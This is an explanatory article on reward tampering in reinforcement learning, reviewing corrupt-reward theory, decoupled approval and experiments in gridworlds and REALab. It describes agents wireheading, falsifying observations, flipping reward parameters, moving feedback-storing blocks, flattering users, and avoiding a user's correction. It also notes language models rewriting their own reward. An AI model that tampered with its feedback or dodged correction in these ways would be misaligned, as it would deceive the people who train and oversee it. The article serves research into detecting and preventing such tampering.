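# Decoupled approval and tamperable-feedback environments: testing reward-tampering theory on trained agents

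## What reward-corruption theory predicts and what a test of it needs

Reward tampering occurs when a machine-learning agent interferes with the process that scores it, so that the score no longer reflects how well it does the task its designers had in mind. The worry comes from theoretical work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Training pushes such a system towards high scores, and altering the scoring may raise the score more than doing the task does. Since 2017 researchers have built simulated worlds in which an agent can alter its own scoring, and have trained agents in them to see whether tampering appears and whether any remedy stops it. One remedy is decoupled approval, proposed in 2020 by a group at the AI company DeepMind, in which the agent carries out one action and learns from a judgement of another, separately sampled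 action.

At each time step in a reinforcement learning problem, the agent is in some *state* (for a robot, its own position and that of everything around it), picks an *action*, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, usually with some randomness, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

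Textbook MDPs also rest on the usually unstated assumption that the agent receives the same reward that the reward function produced. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. It holds in an ordinary simulator because the reward is sent outside the simulated world, where the agent's actions can't affect it. It may fail when the source of the reward is in the same world as the agent, such as a sensor the agent can cover or a person it can persuade.

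### Corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the failure a mathematical form. Their corrupt reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with two reward functions instead of one. The true reward Ṙ(s) expresses what the designers want in state s, and the observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives there. A corruption function C links the two:

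R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The subscript shows that the distortion depends on the state. One of their examples is a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. There, C turns every true reward into 1, the maximum, while elsewhere it leaves the reward unchanged. A robot that learns to maximise observed reward will stay in the shower, even if its owner doesn't want it there.

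The first result about this model is that no learner does well if the corruption function is unrestricted. Everitt and colleagues measured performance by regret, the true reward an agent forgoes compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. They proved that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a world has true reward Ṙ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and corruption C, its mirror has true reward 1 − Ṙ and a corruption that first flips the reward back to Ṙ and then applies C. The agent observes the same reward in every state of both worlds, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it cannot rule out that the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is sound.

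Designing a learner to treat observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of pursuing it for its own sake, does not help much on its own. Everitt and colleagues severely restricted the problem, with a known set of safe states, a cap on the number of corrupt states, plenty of well-rewarded states and an agent free to move anywhere and stay there. They could still construct cases in which this learner did as badly as an ordinary one. In these cases the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states outside the safe set, so with ten such states it approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1. The learner settles on the state with the best observed reward and cannot tell from its data that this state is corrupt.

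The theorem implies that every remedy for tampering rests on some assumption about what corruption can do. An experiment can satisfy that assumption and test whether the mathematical result holds for neural networks, or violate it and measure how much protection remains.

### Learning about one state from another

Everitt and colleagues traced the problem to the fact that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a state inflates its own reward, the agent therefore never sees evidence that contradicts it. Their solution is decoupled feedback, in which the agent in each state s receives a report on the reward of some other, randomly chosen state s′. The report may be wrong if s is corrupt.

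The theory's smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Both readings could be right, the true rewards could both be 0 with the second state corrupt, or they could both be 1 with the first corrupt. The learner can exclude only the case in which both readings are false. A decoupled learner receives a report of both states' rewards in each state. If both reports are "0 and 1", any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. The agent knows that at most one is, so it can conclude that the true rewards are 0 and 1.

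If at most q states are corrupt, a learner can recover the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote among the observations identifies the true reward. Standard reinforcement learning meets neither condition unless no states are corrupt. Having a human carefully evaluate situations while the agent is in the laboratory can meet the first condition.

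The result assumes that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, so that reports received in a corrupt state are distorted and reports received in any other state are correct, whichever state they describe. This is plausible for a broken sensor, but a human evaluator with a consistent bias would give the same wrong report whatever state the agent was in. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors need other assumptions.

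### Tampering and gaming

The 2017 model deliberately covers two failures that later work treats separately. One is reward gaming, as in one of the model's examples, an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing video game in 2016. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning run would, but lost every race. The game counted points as its programmers intended, but points were a poor proxy for winning.

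Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to tamper with its reward by setting its score directly, though such an agent is so far hypothetical.

In gaming, the reward function differs from what the designer wanted, whereas in tampering, the reward the agent receives differs from the reward the function issued. A better reward function would fix the boat's behavior but would not stop an agent that can overwrite the function's output. A single system can have both problems. In one of Kumar and colleagues' scenarios, an AI manages an economy and receives its reward from a list of indicators. The AI is gaming the reward if it neglects whatever the list leaves out, and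 tampering with it if it influences the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls but actual unemployment does not.

Recent papers draw these distinctions less clearly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed reward signals and learning environments with too few constraints, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats specification gaming, reward tampering and "wireheading" (an agent's modification of its own reward processing) as separate categories, although other authors use the last two terms for much the same thing. An experiment can avoid this ambiguity if the designer writes a reward function that expresses the task correctly and gives the agent access only to the channel that carries the reward. Any gap the agent then opens between score and performance is tampering.

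### The corrupt feedback MDP

Kumar and colleagues made that choice, and extended the 2017 model to suit it. Agents learn from more than rewards: a person may demonstrate what to do, or comment on an action the agent has merely proposed. The general word for any such signal is feedback. A corrupt feedback MDP, or CFMDP, is a tuple

(S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c)

in which S and A are the sets of states and actions, D the possible feedback, K the possible queries an agent can put to whoever supplies the feedback, p the distribution of starting states, f the transition function that gives the next state, r the true reward function, γ the discount factor and c the corruption function.

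One time step runs as follows.

1. In state Sₜ the agent takes an action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ.
2. The feedback provider answers with the true feedback, Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The action takes effect, and the world moves to the state Sₜ₊₁.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback, D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), and learns from it.

The provider forms its answer in the old state, but the agent receives it through the new state, which the agent's action helped bring about. An action can therefore distort the feedback the agent receives on that same step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action taken, Kₜ = Aₜ, so the distorted feedback is about the action that caused the distortion.

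Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave the feedback function δ out of the tuple because they separate two jobs that the usual formalism combines. An environment designer fixes the task and the true reward r, which is used only to grade the agent afterwards. An agent designer picks the learning algorithm and δ, and may choose rewards, demonstrations or anything else that helps. Researchers can therefore use one environment to compare agents that learn from quite different signals, all graded on the same r. Kumar and colleagues also built REALab, a 3D platform with this design, in which the feedback is held in objects that the agent can move.

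The recurring example is a personal assistant whose user supplies the feedback. The state includes the user's frame of mind, and the corruption function is the difference between what the user reports and what the user would have preferred before any manipulation. An assistant that nudges its user towards addictive games may make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, and so receive higher ratings.

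### Approval and myopic optimisation

A reward measures how things are going at one moment, so an agent that learns from rewards has to work out which of its earlier actions helped. With approval, the supervisor does that work instead. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, define approval as feedback on an action that already takes the action's long-term consequences into account. If the supervisor prefers action a₁ to a₂ in state s, then δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂), where δ is the approval. The values of δ don't have to mean anything beyond this ranking. A policy is approval-optimal if it attains the highest expected approval available in every state.

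Since the score for an action already accounts for its future consequences, the agent doesn't need to look ahead. In myopic optimisation, it treats approval as a reward and sets γ to zero, so that it chooses each action only for its immediate score. This requires a supervisor who knows the environment well enough that following the approved action at each step leads to the highest total reward. Uesato and colleagues assume such a supervisor, and in their experiments they use a neural network that has already learned the task in its place.

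Myopia removes the incentive for tampering that only raises later rewards. An agent with γ = 0 gains nothing by walking across a room to reach its reward sensor, because the extra reward would come on a later step. But the agent can still gain from tampering that raises its reward immediately. Suppose the assistant can either answer a question, which the user would score 3, or flatter the user, which the user would score 1 on reflection. Suppose also that successful flattery puts the user in a mood that adds 5 to the next score. The assistant then observes 3 for the answer and 6 for successful flattery. Uesato and colleagues show that, in general, a myopic learner of this type picks the action that maximises δ(s, a) plus the expected corruption in the next state. The assistant therefore prefers flattery if its probability of success times 5 exceeds the 2 points of true approval it gives up,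 which means flattery has to work more than 40% of the time.

The corruption in this example shifts the feedback by the same amount for every query, and even this especially simple form is enough to mislead the learner. Decoupled approval keeps the approval feedback and the myopia but changes which action the supervisor scores.

### Capability and incentive

Whether an agent tampers depends on whether it can and whether its training rewards it for doing so. Everitt and colleagues (2021) combined these conditions in a definition, under which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The ability to tamper depends heavily on circumstances, several of which Kumar and colleagues list. A robot will have difficulty reaching a reward computer in another building. An agent that gives high-level instructions to other software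 may be able to tamper in one step, while one that controls low-level movements would need many. The risk is higher still if the task requires the agent to interact with the source of its feedback, as when an assistant has to talk to the person rating it.

Capability also grows with better algorithms and more computing power, so theorists concentrate on incentives. If an agent refrains from tampering only because it has not found a way to do it, its successor may still tamper. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Cohen, Hutter and Osborne with analyzing the limiting case, in which an advanced agent intervenes in the provision of its own reward.

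Uesato and colleagues define incentives in two senses, both based on how the training algorithm behaves. Theorists often start instead with a utility function and ask what an agent maximising it would do. Uesato and colleagues object that a training algorithm does not specify which function it maximises, and that two algorithms using the same feedback may learn different policies.

*Aligned update incentives* concern single learning steps. Let θₜ be the policy's adjustable parameters at step t, and let R̄(θ) be the expected true approval, in a given state, of an action that the policy with parameters θ selects. Each update is random because it depends on which actions the agent sampled, so the definition uses the average update. The incentives are aligned if, in every state and at every step, R̄ at the average new parameters is at least R̄(θₜ). The flattering assistant fails this condition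 if it learns by policy gradients, which shift probability towards actions with above-average observed scores. Once flattery works often enough, the average update makes flattery more likely and lowers true approval.

*Aligned convergence incentives* concern the end of training. An algorithm incentivises a policy π if the policies it produces converge to π with probability one. The incentives are aligned if π is also approval-optimal.

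Both senses are needed. Optimisation of neural networks is usually too irregular for a convergence proof, so the update condition may be the only theoretical guarantee available, but it does not determine which policy training will end with. Neither sense settles how a policy will generalise, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that had no incentive to tamper in training may still tamper in a situation unlike any it trained on.

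### What a test must show

An agent that does not tamper may have no incentive to, or it may never have learned how, and its behavior looks the same in both cases. Most requirements for a good experiment follow from this ambiguity.

A test needs a way for the agent to tamper with its feedback and a way for the experimenter to detect the tampering. In a simulation this is easy, because the experimenter can record the feedback issued and the feedback received, then compare them. The experimenter also needs a separate record of the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general advice to log real task metrics separately from the training reward, because the policy optimises the reward as implemented. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) applies similar reasoning to gaming. Its environment has a deliberate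 gap between proxy and true reward, so the experimenter can measure exactly how a remedy affects that gap.

A test also needs an environment in which a standard learner discovers how to tamper during ordinary training. If the standard learner never tampers there, the absence of tampering under a proposed remedy is no evidence that the remedy works. In some of the REALab experiments, agents could complete their tasks without touching the objects that held their feedback, and Kumar and colleagues had to move these objects closer before the agents explored enough to discover what moving them did. Such tuning is legitimate in a test of incentives, but the resulting tampering rates don't show how often tampering would arise without it. The same reservation applies to language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that models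 have gone on from simple specification gaming to rewriting their own reward, but adds that they did so after an artificial training curriculum that may have no natural counterpart.

A control is necessary because agents also cause corruption by accident, for example while exploring at random. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. Instead, they count an agent design as tampering if it causes more corruption than a baseline design. The natural baseline is an agent that learns the same task from true rewards it cannot alter. Any corruption this agent causes comes from accidents or from the task itself, so only corruption beyond that level is evidence of an incentive to tamper.

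Finally, the remedy has to reduce corruption to about the baseline level while the agent still does its job. An agent that stands still will never tamper, so a low tampering rate means little without the true return. If a remedy has several parts, as decoupled approval does, the experiment has to test them separately. An agent that learns myopically from approval of its own actions differs from a decoupled one only in which action the supervisor scores. If both stop tampering, myopia was enough in that environment, and the experiment hasn't shown that decoupling helps.

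## Early gridworlds with a reward source the agent can alter

Early tests of these ideas used gridworlds, in which an agent moves one cell at a time around a small grid. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) chose gridworlds for *AI Safety Gridworlds* because the learning problem is simple and few other factors can confound the result. They also saw them as a minimal safety check, since an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave well where the stakes are real. Four gridworlds with a reward source the agent can alter appeared between 2016 and 2019. They differ in what the agent can alter and in whether it has to discover that it can do so.

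### Planning towards a planted exploit

The oldest of the four is a browser demonstration from *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), which implements in JavaScript several agents derived from AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. The agent in this demonstration holds a set of candidate models of its world, weights them by how well they fit what it has observed, and plans by simulating possible futures six steps ahead. Its usual task is to search a maze for a dispenser, a tile that gives 100 points three times out of four, and it loses 1 point for each step between tiles.

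To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added another special tile. Once the agent steps on it, every later reward becomes the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely, about 10¹⁶. That is more than a hundred trillion times the 75 points per step that the usual dispenser gives on average. At first the agent explores the maze in search of the dispenser, as intended. When the tile comes within six steps, the agent abandons the search and walks straight to it. After that, every action gives the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

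The agent headed for a tile it had never stepped on, so the tile's effect must already have been part of the model it planned with. In the thesis's standard set-up, the candidate models differ only in where the dispenser is. The demonstration therefore shows what a planner does when it knows it can tamper, but does not show whether a learner would discover that it can. Aslanides ran his main comparisons 50 times per configuration but gives no averaged results for this demonstration. Still, it clearly separates capability from incentive. The tile was worth the same from the first step, but the agent would have seemed well behaved to an observer as long as the tile lay beyond its planning horizon.

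In Everitt and colleagues' 2017 corrupt reward MDP, some states display the wrong reward, and the agent can choose to stay in one without having to alter anything. Their paper ends with simple experiments that illustrate its results. An ordinary learner's failure in such a world isn't much of a finding, because the designer decides which state displays the highest reward and can choose a worthless one.

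Everitt and colleagues took one remedy, quantilisation, from earlier work by Taylor. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward reaches a set threshold, rather than seeking the highest reward. It is therefore no more likely to choose a state with an inflated reward than any other state that reaches the threshold.

The benefit depends on how many good states there are. Suppose N honest states reach the threshold δ, and q worthless states falsely display a reward above it. An agent that picks one of these states at random and stays there then has an expected true reward per step of at least

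δ × N / (N + q)

In an example world of 100 states, one state is corrupt. It is worthless but displays the maximum reward of 1, which no honest state matches. Following one of the assumptions in the 2017 paper, 50 of the honest states pay 0.5 or more, 10 of them pay 0.9 or more, and one pays 0.99. A maximiser goes to the corrupt state and earns nothing. A quantiliser earns at least 0.49 on average with a threshold of 0.5, and at least 0.82 with a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.99, only the best honest state and the corrupt one qualify, so the average falls to about 0.5. The threshold has to be high enough to exclude mediocre states but low enough that the corrupt state is only a small share of those that qualify.

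Everitt and colleagues claim only that quantilisation may help when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Tampering can easily break that condition. In the AIXIjs maze, one visit to the special tile makes every position on the grid show the maximum reward, while the only legitimate source of high reward is a single dispenser. A quantiliser that chose at random among all these high-reward states would nearly always choose a corrupt one.

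### Learning to falsify an observation

Agents had to find the exploit by trial and error in the tomato-watering task, one of nine environments from Leike and colleagues. The agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its tile. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so an unattended plant stays wet for about 33 steps on average. The reward at each step is the number of plants that appear watered.

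One tile holds a bucket. When the agent walks onto it, the bucket goes over the agent's head and all the plants look watered, although their condition doesn't change. The reward function uses the agent's observations, so the agent receives the maximum reward for as long as it stays there. Actually watering the plants requires constant walking and can never get the agent more reward than that.

Leike and colleagues measure the damage with a second function, the performance function, which they hide from the agent. In this task it counts the plants that are actually wet. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and a plant that starts wet and gets no more water has only about a 5% chance of being wet at the end. An agent that spends the episode under the bucket therefore gets a perfect reward while its performance falls towards zero.

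Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts its policy directly, using the actions that the current policy has just taken. Rainbow estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and can reuse older experience. Both used small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps. Their only information about the bucket came from the grid they observed and the reward that followed. The researchers ran each agent with 20 random seeds, discarded the worst quarter of the runs and averaged the remaining 15.

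Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward but scored poorly on the hidden performance function, because they had learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes. Unlike the AIXIjs agent, they started without a model of the exploit, so their behavior is evidence that ordinary training can lead an agent to tamper.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how readily this happens. Leike and colleagues say the agents needed considerable tuning to maximise even the visible reward well, because random movement explores a grid inefficiently. They also expected the failure, since neither algorithm has a mechanism to prevent it. They tested no remedy and trained no control agent on the performance function. Their plots mark the best average performance any policy could reach, which shows how far the agents fell short but not how well the same algorithms would have watered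 tomatoes without the bucket.

Leike and colleagues class the task as a slightly different form of reward gaming. It fits better with what Everitt and colleagues (2021) call tampering with the input of the reward function, where the function is correct but receives false information. A 2025 gridworld in which the agent can block a camera has the same structure.

When the agent and the reward function share one observation, an agent that corrupts the function's input also corrupts its own. Everitt and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need accurate observations to earn its reward. Under the bucket, the agent doesn't need them, because its best action is to stay where it is, whatever state the tomatoes are in.

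### Changing the reward function itself

The rocks-and-diamonds world of 2019 lets the agent interfere one stage later, with the function that turns observations into rewards. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its designers want diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the reward at time t is

Rₜ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

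The reward function's two parameters θ, one for diamonds and one for rocks, are tiles on the grid. Each flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. Another tile represents the user, and passing over it sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds at the start of the episode, so the agent needs this correction.

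Everitt and colleagues define tampering here as either standing on a parameter tile or walking around the user and so avoiding the correction. An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything. Each rock it brings in then raises its observed reward by one point and lowers the intended reward by one point.

The remedy they examine is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent must be able to read its reward function, not just receive rewards, so that it can use the function to evaluate predicted futures.

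1. It reads the present parameters, θₖ.
2. It predicts which states Sₖ₊₁, Sₖ₊₂ and so on would follow under each possible policy.
3. It scores all of these states with θₖ, even if the policy would change the parameters along the way.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total, then starts again with whatever the parameters are at the next step.

A standard agent chooses its policy to maximise the sum of R(Sᵢ; θᵢ), where θᵢ are the parameters that will be in force when state Sᵢ arrives. The current-reward-function agent maximises the sum of R(Sᵢ; θₖ), where θₖ are the present parameters, and this removes the benefit of tampering. Suppose the parameters are at their intended values, and the agent can either push a diamond into the goal area or first flip the rock parameter from −1 to +1 and then push in a diamond and a rock. Once the objects are in place, a standard agent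 expects 1 point per step from the first plan and 2 from the second. The current-reward-function agent still counts the rock as −1, so it scores the second plan at 0 per step and leaves the tile that changes the parameter alone.

This agent may pursue different goals at different times because the parameters may change between steps. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's behavior depends on whether it accounts for such changes when it plans.

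If the agent foresees that a changed reward function would make its later actions work against its present goal, its only reason to influence the function is to preserve it. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the initial function is wrong, an optimal agent of this type gathers rocks and stays off the parameter tiles. It also avoids the user to keep the function unchanged, which is the only form of tampering that the method still gives it a reason to attempt.

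An agent that ignores future changes plans as if it will always choose actions using its current reward parameters. It has no incentive to change them or keep them from changing, so it doesn't visit the parameter tiles or go out of its way to avoid the user. It receives the user's correction along the way and gathers diamonds. This type of agent is also simpler to program because it doesn't have to predict how its reward function will change. However, it won't protect a good reward function from accidental changes either.

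Both conclusions rest on the assumptions that the reward parameters affect nothing except the agent's reward, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the parameters' own future values. For the agent that anticipates changes, the parameters must also carry no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues point out that the first assumption could fail if, for example, an agent altered its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

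The method also does not solve the tomato bucket problem. If the reward function takes only observations as input, a plan that falsifies them scores well under the current function too. Everitt and colleagues address this problem in another version of their grid, where the agent can stick up to four fake pictures of diamonds to its camera lens at a time. Their preferred solution there is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that predicts its observations well has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, so its belief can stay accurate when the picture is false. The reward function must then interpret the belief correctly, or the agent can exploit the function's errors.

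The analysis so far concerns optimal agents. Everitt and colleagues trained no agents in their paper, and name empirical checks as an important next step. A companion blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, does include trained agents, in a variant of the grid. The variant borrows from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing the words that state them. Here a word determines whether the agent is rewarded for collecting diamonds or rocks. The word is initially set to diamonds, as the user wants, but the grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns the most reward by pushing the word first and then collecting rocks.

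A standard reinforcement learner quickly discovered this strategy, while the current-reward-function agent did not tamper. The standard agent collected more reward, but the other agent was much better at collecting diamonds. Of the four gridworlds, this is the one with a clear report that a trained standard agent tampered and a trained agent with a remedy did not.

The trained version of the remedy learns two value functions instead of simulating futures. One predicts the number of rocks in the goal area, and the other predicts the number of diamonds. At each step, the agent maximises whichever one the word currently specifies. If the agent pushes the word by accident, it switches to maximising rocks.

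In this design, the agent is told how to read the word, and it learns from separate counts of rocks and diamonds, which stay accurate when the agent pushes the word. Part of its advantage over the standard agent may therefore come from better information, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of changing the objective. Because the word was correct at the start, the experiment also didn't test whether a trained agent would accept a correction, which is where the theory's two types of agent differ.

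Giving an agent this much access to its reward function is harder when the access itself can be corrupted. Kumar and colleagues mention current-reward-function optimisation as an algorithm that needs to exchange much more information with its feedback provider than REALab's movable objects can carry, since each object stores feedback as a single number.

### Two objections

In their account of REALab, Kumar and colleagues raise two objections to these early gridworlds. One concerns the hidden performance functions of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the environment supplies the reward and the agent's designer cannot choose what the agent learns from. They argue that an agent that has only ever received one reward function has no clear way to learn to maximise a different one.

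Leike and colleagues had anticipated the complaint. They ask how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket only distorts its view and isn't an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. They concede that the tasks can seem unfair, but argue that such tasks show how a flawed reward affects behavior and draw attention to the dangers of maximising reward without restriction. Since any reward function may be flawed, they want agents that follow the intent behind it rather than its literal specification.

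They would also accept solutions that build in a general rule of thumb, such as a preference for reversible actions, or that let people supply feedback, demonstrations or advice, as long as none of it concerns the agent's behavior in the test environment itself. Training an agent on the hidden score would be cheating. For environments where the agent's observations can be altered, they suggest it may be crucial for the agent to learn about the reward of states it hasn't visited, for example by asking about hypothetical situations.

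The two groups therefore disagree less than the objection suggests. Both hold that the agent needs information from outside the given reward, and Kumar and colleagues make the agent designer responsible for choosing it. In the tomato experiment, though, the objection is right that no learner could tell the bucket from a real sprinkler through its own experience, because both would produce identical observations and rewards. The task can show that standard agents tamper, but it can't test a remedy until someone adds another source of information. The rocks-and-diamonds world has such a source in the user tile, or in the initial state of the reward word.

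Kumar and colleagues direct their other objection at two further gridworlds, but it also applies to most of the environments here. They wanted tampering in REALab to arise from the ordinary physics of the world rather than from extra rules added to model it. The wireheading tile, the bucket and the parameter tiles depend on such rules. The pushable word is a partial exception, because the agent moves it just as it moves a rock. Kumar and colleagues name *Baba Is You* among the inspirations for REALab. They accept that gridworlds allow quick experiments and that tampering could arise naturally in one, but they found it easier to reuse an existing 3D physics engine.

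A learning algorithm updates its policy on the rewards it receives, whether or not the designer specially added the rule that produced them. A special tile can therefore show that standard training gives an agent an incentive to tamper, but not how often the agent would come across tampering while working. The same is true of the REALab set-ups in which the researchers moved the feedback objects closer. A special tile is also an easy test for any remedy that works by recognising tampering, because there are only one or two forms to recognise.

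Leike and colleagues warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that it is absent, and that simple grids leave out the complications of harder tasks. They proposed building similar tests in 3D worlds with physics as the next step.

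## REALab: feedback stored in objects the agent can move

REALab, which Kumar and colleagues described in November 2020, is a 3D test world with simulated physics that runs on the game engine Unity. The agent controls a figure, sees from its point of view and has a fixed time to collect apples, much as in DeepMind's earlier 3D tasks. All feedback passes through physical objects that the agent can push or throw, whereas an ordinary simulator sends rewards through a separate channel.

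In Unlock Door, the main task in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a large room contains small apples worth 1 point each. A locked room contains a large apple worth 10 points, and the agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The agent can do all this without touching the objects that hold its feedback.

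### How two blocks store a number

Kumar and colleagues call these objects registers. The register used in the experiments consists of a base block and an offset block, and it stores a value as the distance between them.

A simplified register on a straight line shows what happens when the agent interferes. Suppose the line has one mark for each point of feedback, like a ruler, and the base block starts at mark 0. The simulator writes a value by putting the offset block at the mark with that number. The reading is the offset block's mark minus the base block's mark.

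| Step | What the agent does | True feedback | Offset block at | Base block at | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects a small apple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Knocks the offset block 12 marks forward | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | Touches nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Pushes the base block 12 marks back | 0 | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| 5 | Touches nothing | 0 | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| 6 | Collects a small apple | 1 | 1 | −12 | 13 |

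Knocking the offset block corrupts one reading, because the next write puts the block back in place. Nothing puts the base block back, so every later reading is 12 points too high until something moves the block again. In REALab, according to Uesato and colleagues, tampering with the offset block likewise corrupts the feedback for the next time step, while tampering with the base block corrupts it for all later steps.

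For an agent that plans ahead, the base block is a much better target than the other block. In Unlock Door, an agent trained on rewards it cannot alter earns about 15 points per episode. With the base block 12 marks out of place, an agent would observe 24 points in two steps without collecting anything. The shift also gives the agent a reason to put off collecting the large apple for as long as time allows, because the apple now registers as 22 points but ends the episode, while standing still registers as 12 points at every step. A myopic agent doesn't value this lasting effect, because it gains from moving either block only through the next reading.

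### Who decides what the register holds

A register only stores a value. A *feedback provider* computes the feedback and writes it to a register, and *meters* measure the quantities that feedback may depend on, such as apples collected. If the agent has to request feedback on a particular action, its query also goes through a register. A displaced block could therefore corrupt the query as well as the feedback, causing the provider to score a different action from the one the agent meant.

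As in the corrupt feedback MDP, the provider answers before the action takes effect, and the agent reads the answer afterwards. An agent that hits a block can therefore alter the answer before reading it.

Kumar and colleagues propose dividing the work between an environment designer and an agent designer. The environment designer builds the rooms and sets the true reward used for grading, which in Unlock Door is the value of the apples. The agent designer decides what the provider writes. For a standard reinforcement learner, the provider writes the true reward. For an approval-based agent, it writes a score for the query action, and for an imitation learner, it writes a number that identifies the action a demonstrator would take.

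This division answers the complaint that the tomato-watering gridworld is unfair. REALab lets the agent designer request the exact true reward as feedback, but the agent can still fail because it can corrupt that reward before it arrives.

The designer is not allowed to bypass the registers, however, so an agent that receives true rewards directly serves only as a control in these experiments. Uesato and colleagues took their approver, the network that supplies the approval scores, from such an agent, which had learned each task in a version without registers. Their experiments therefore test whether good approval still works when it is delivered through a register, but do not address how a designer would obtain good approval.

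### Counting tampering

The simulator stores both the value the provider wrote and the value the agent read, so the experimenter can subtract one from the other. Small errors in the simulated physics make the two values differ slightly even if the agent touches nothing. Uesato and colleagues therefore count an episode as involving tampering only if the difference exceeds 10 at some point.

The threshold is coarse. An agent that added 9 points to every reading in Unlock Door would never cross it, even though the agent would soon observe more reward than all the apples are worth. The threshold is unlikely to have missed much tampering by the standard agents, whose returns were on a scale roughly 300 times that of the control. An episode with a single knock also counts the same as one in which the agent manipulates the blocks throughout.

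A more serious difficulty is that a block's movement doesn't show why the agent moved it. In Unlock Door, the control agent crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes, although the registers had no effect on the rewards it learned from. Random actions can also move a register early in an episode and leave a constant error until the end.

This is why Kumar and colleagues compare each agent design with a baseline. The comparison depends on the two agents having learned the task about equally well, because an agent that has learned it badly wanders instead of taking short routes to the apples, and may bump into more blocks with no incentive to do so. The true return shows whether the agents collect apples about equally well. The direction of the errors would also help, because accidental knocks should both raise and lower readings, whereas a learner that benefits from tampering should mostly raise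 them. The percentage of episodes over a threshold doesn't show that direction.

The same problem arises in tests of language models. *Hack-Verifiable TextArena*, the testbed in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), contains exploits planted around text games. The agent receives instructions to follow the rules of the game, but none about how it may use the surrounding files. The paper raises the question of whether an agent that triggers an exploit does so deliberately or is exploring. A planted exploit, like a register, makes the event easy to detect, but explaining why it happened requires further evidence.

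A reader raised another worry when Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of the two REALab papers on the forum LessWrong. The reader liked making feedback part of the world but was nervous about relying on a handwritten model of reliable feedback. In REALab, the experimenters do define an intact reading in advance. For most of the agents this matters little during training, because the experimenters use the definition only for grading. It matters more for anyone who hopes to apply the measurement to a real system. For example, a company that asks users to rate its assistant has no record of what each user would have answered without the assistant's influence.

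### REALab as a unit test

Kumar and colleagues hope that REALab can serve as a unit test for tampering incentives. In software development, a unit test runs one component of a program on a case with a known correct result. A wrong result means the component has a fault, but a component that passes may still fail on other cases. Kumar and colleagues therefore call REALab a valid but incomplete test.

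Failure in REALab is arguably informative because the learning algorithm has no information that its feedback comes from a pair of blocks. It receives a number and adjusts the policy to raise it. If the adjustment favours pushing blocks in REALab, the same algorithm should favour any other action that raises the number, once the agent can perform it and has tried it often enough.

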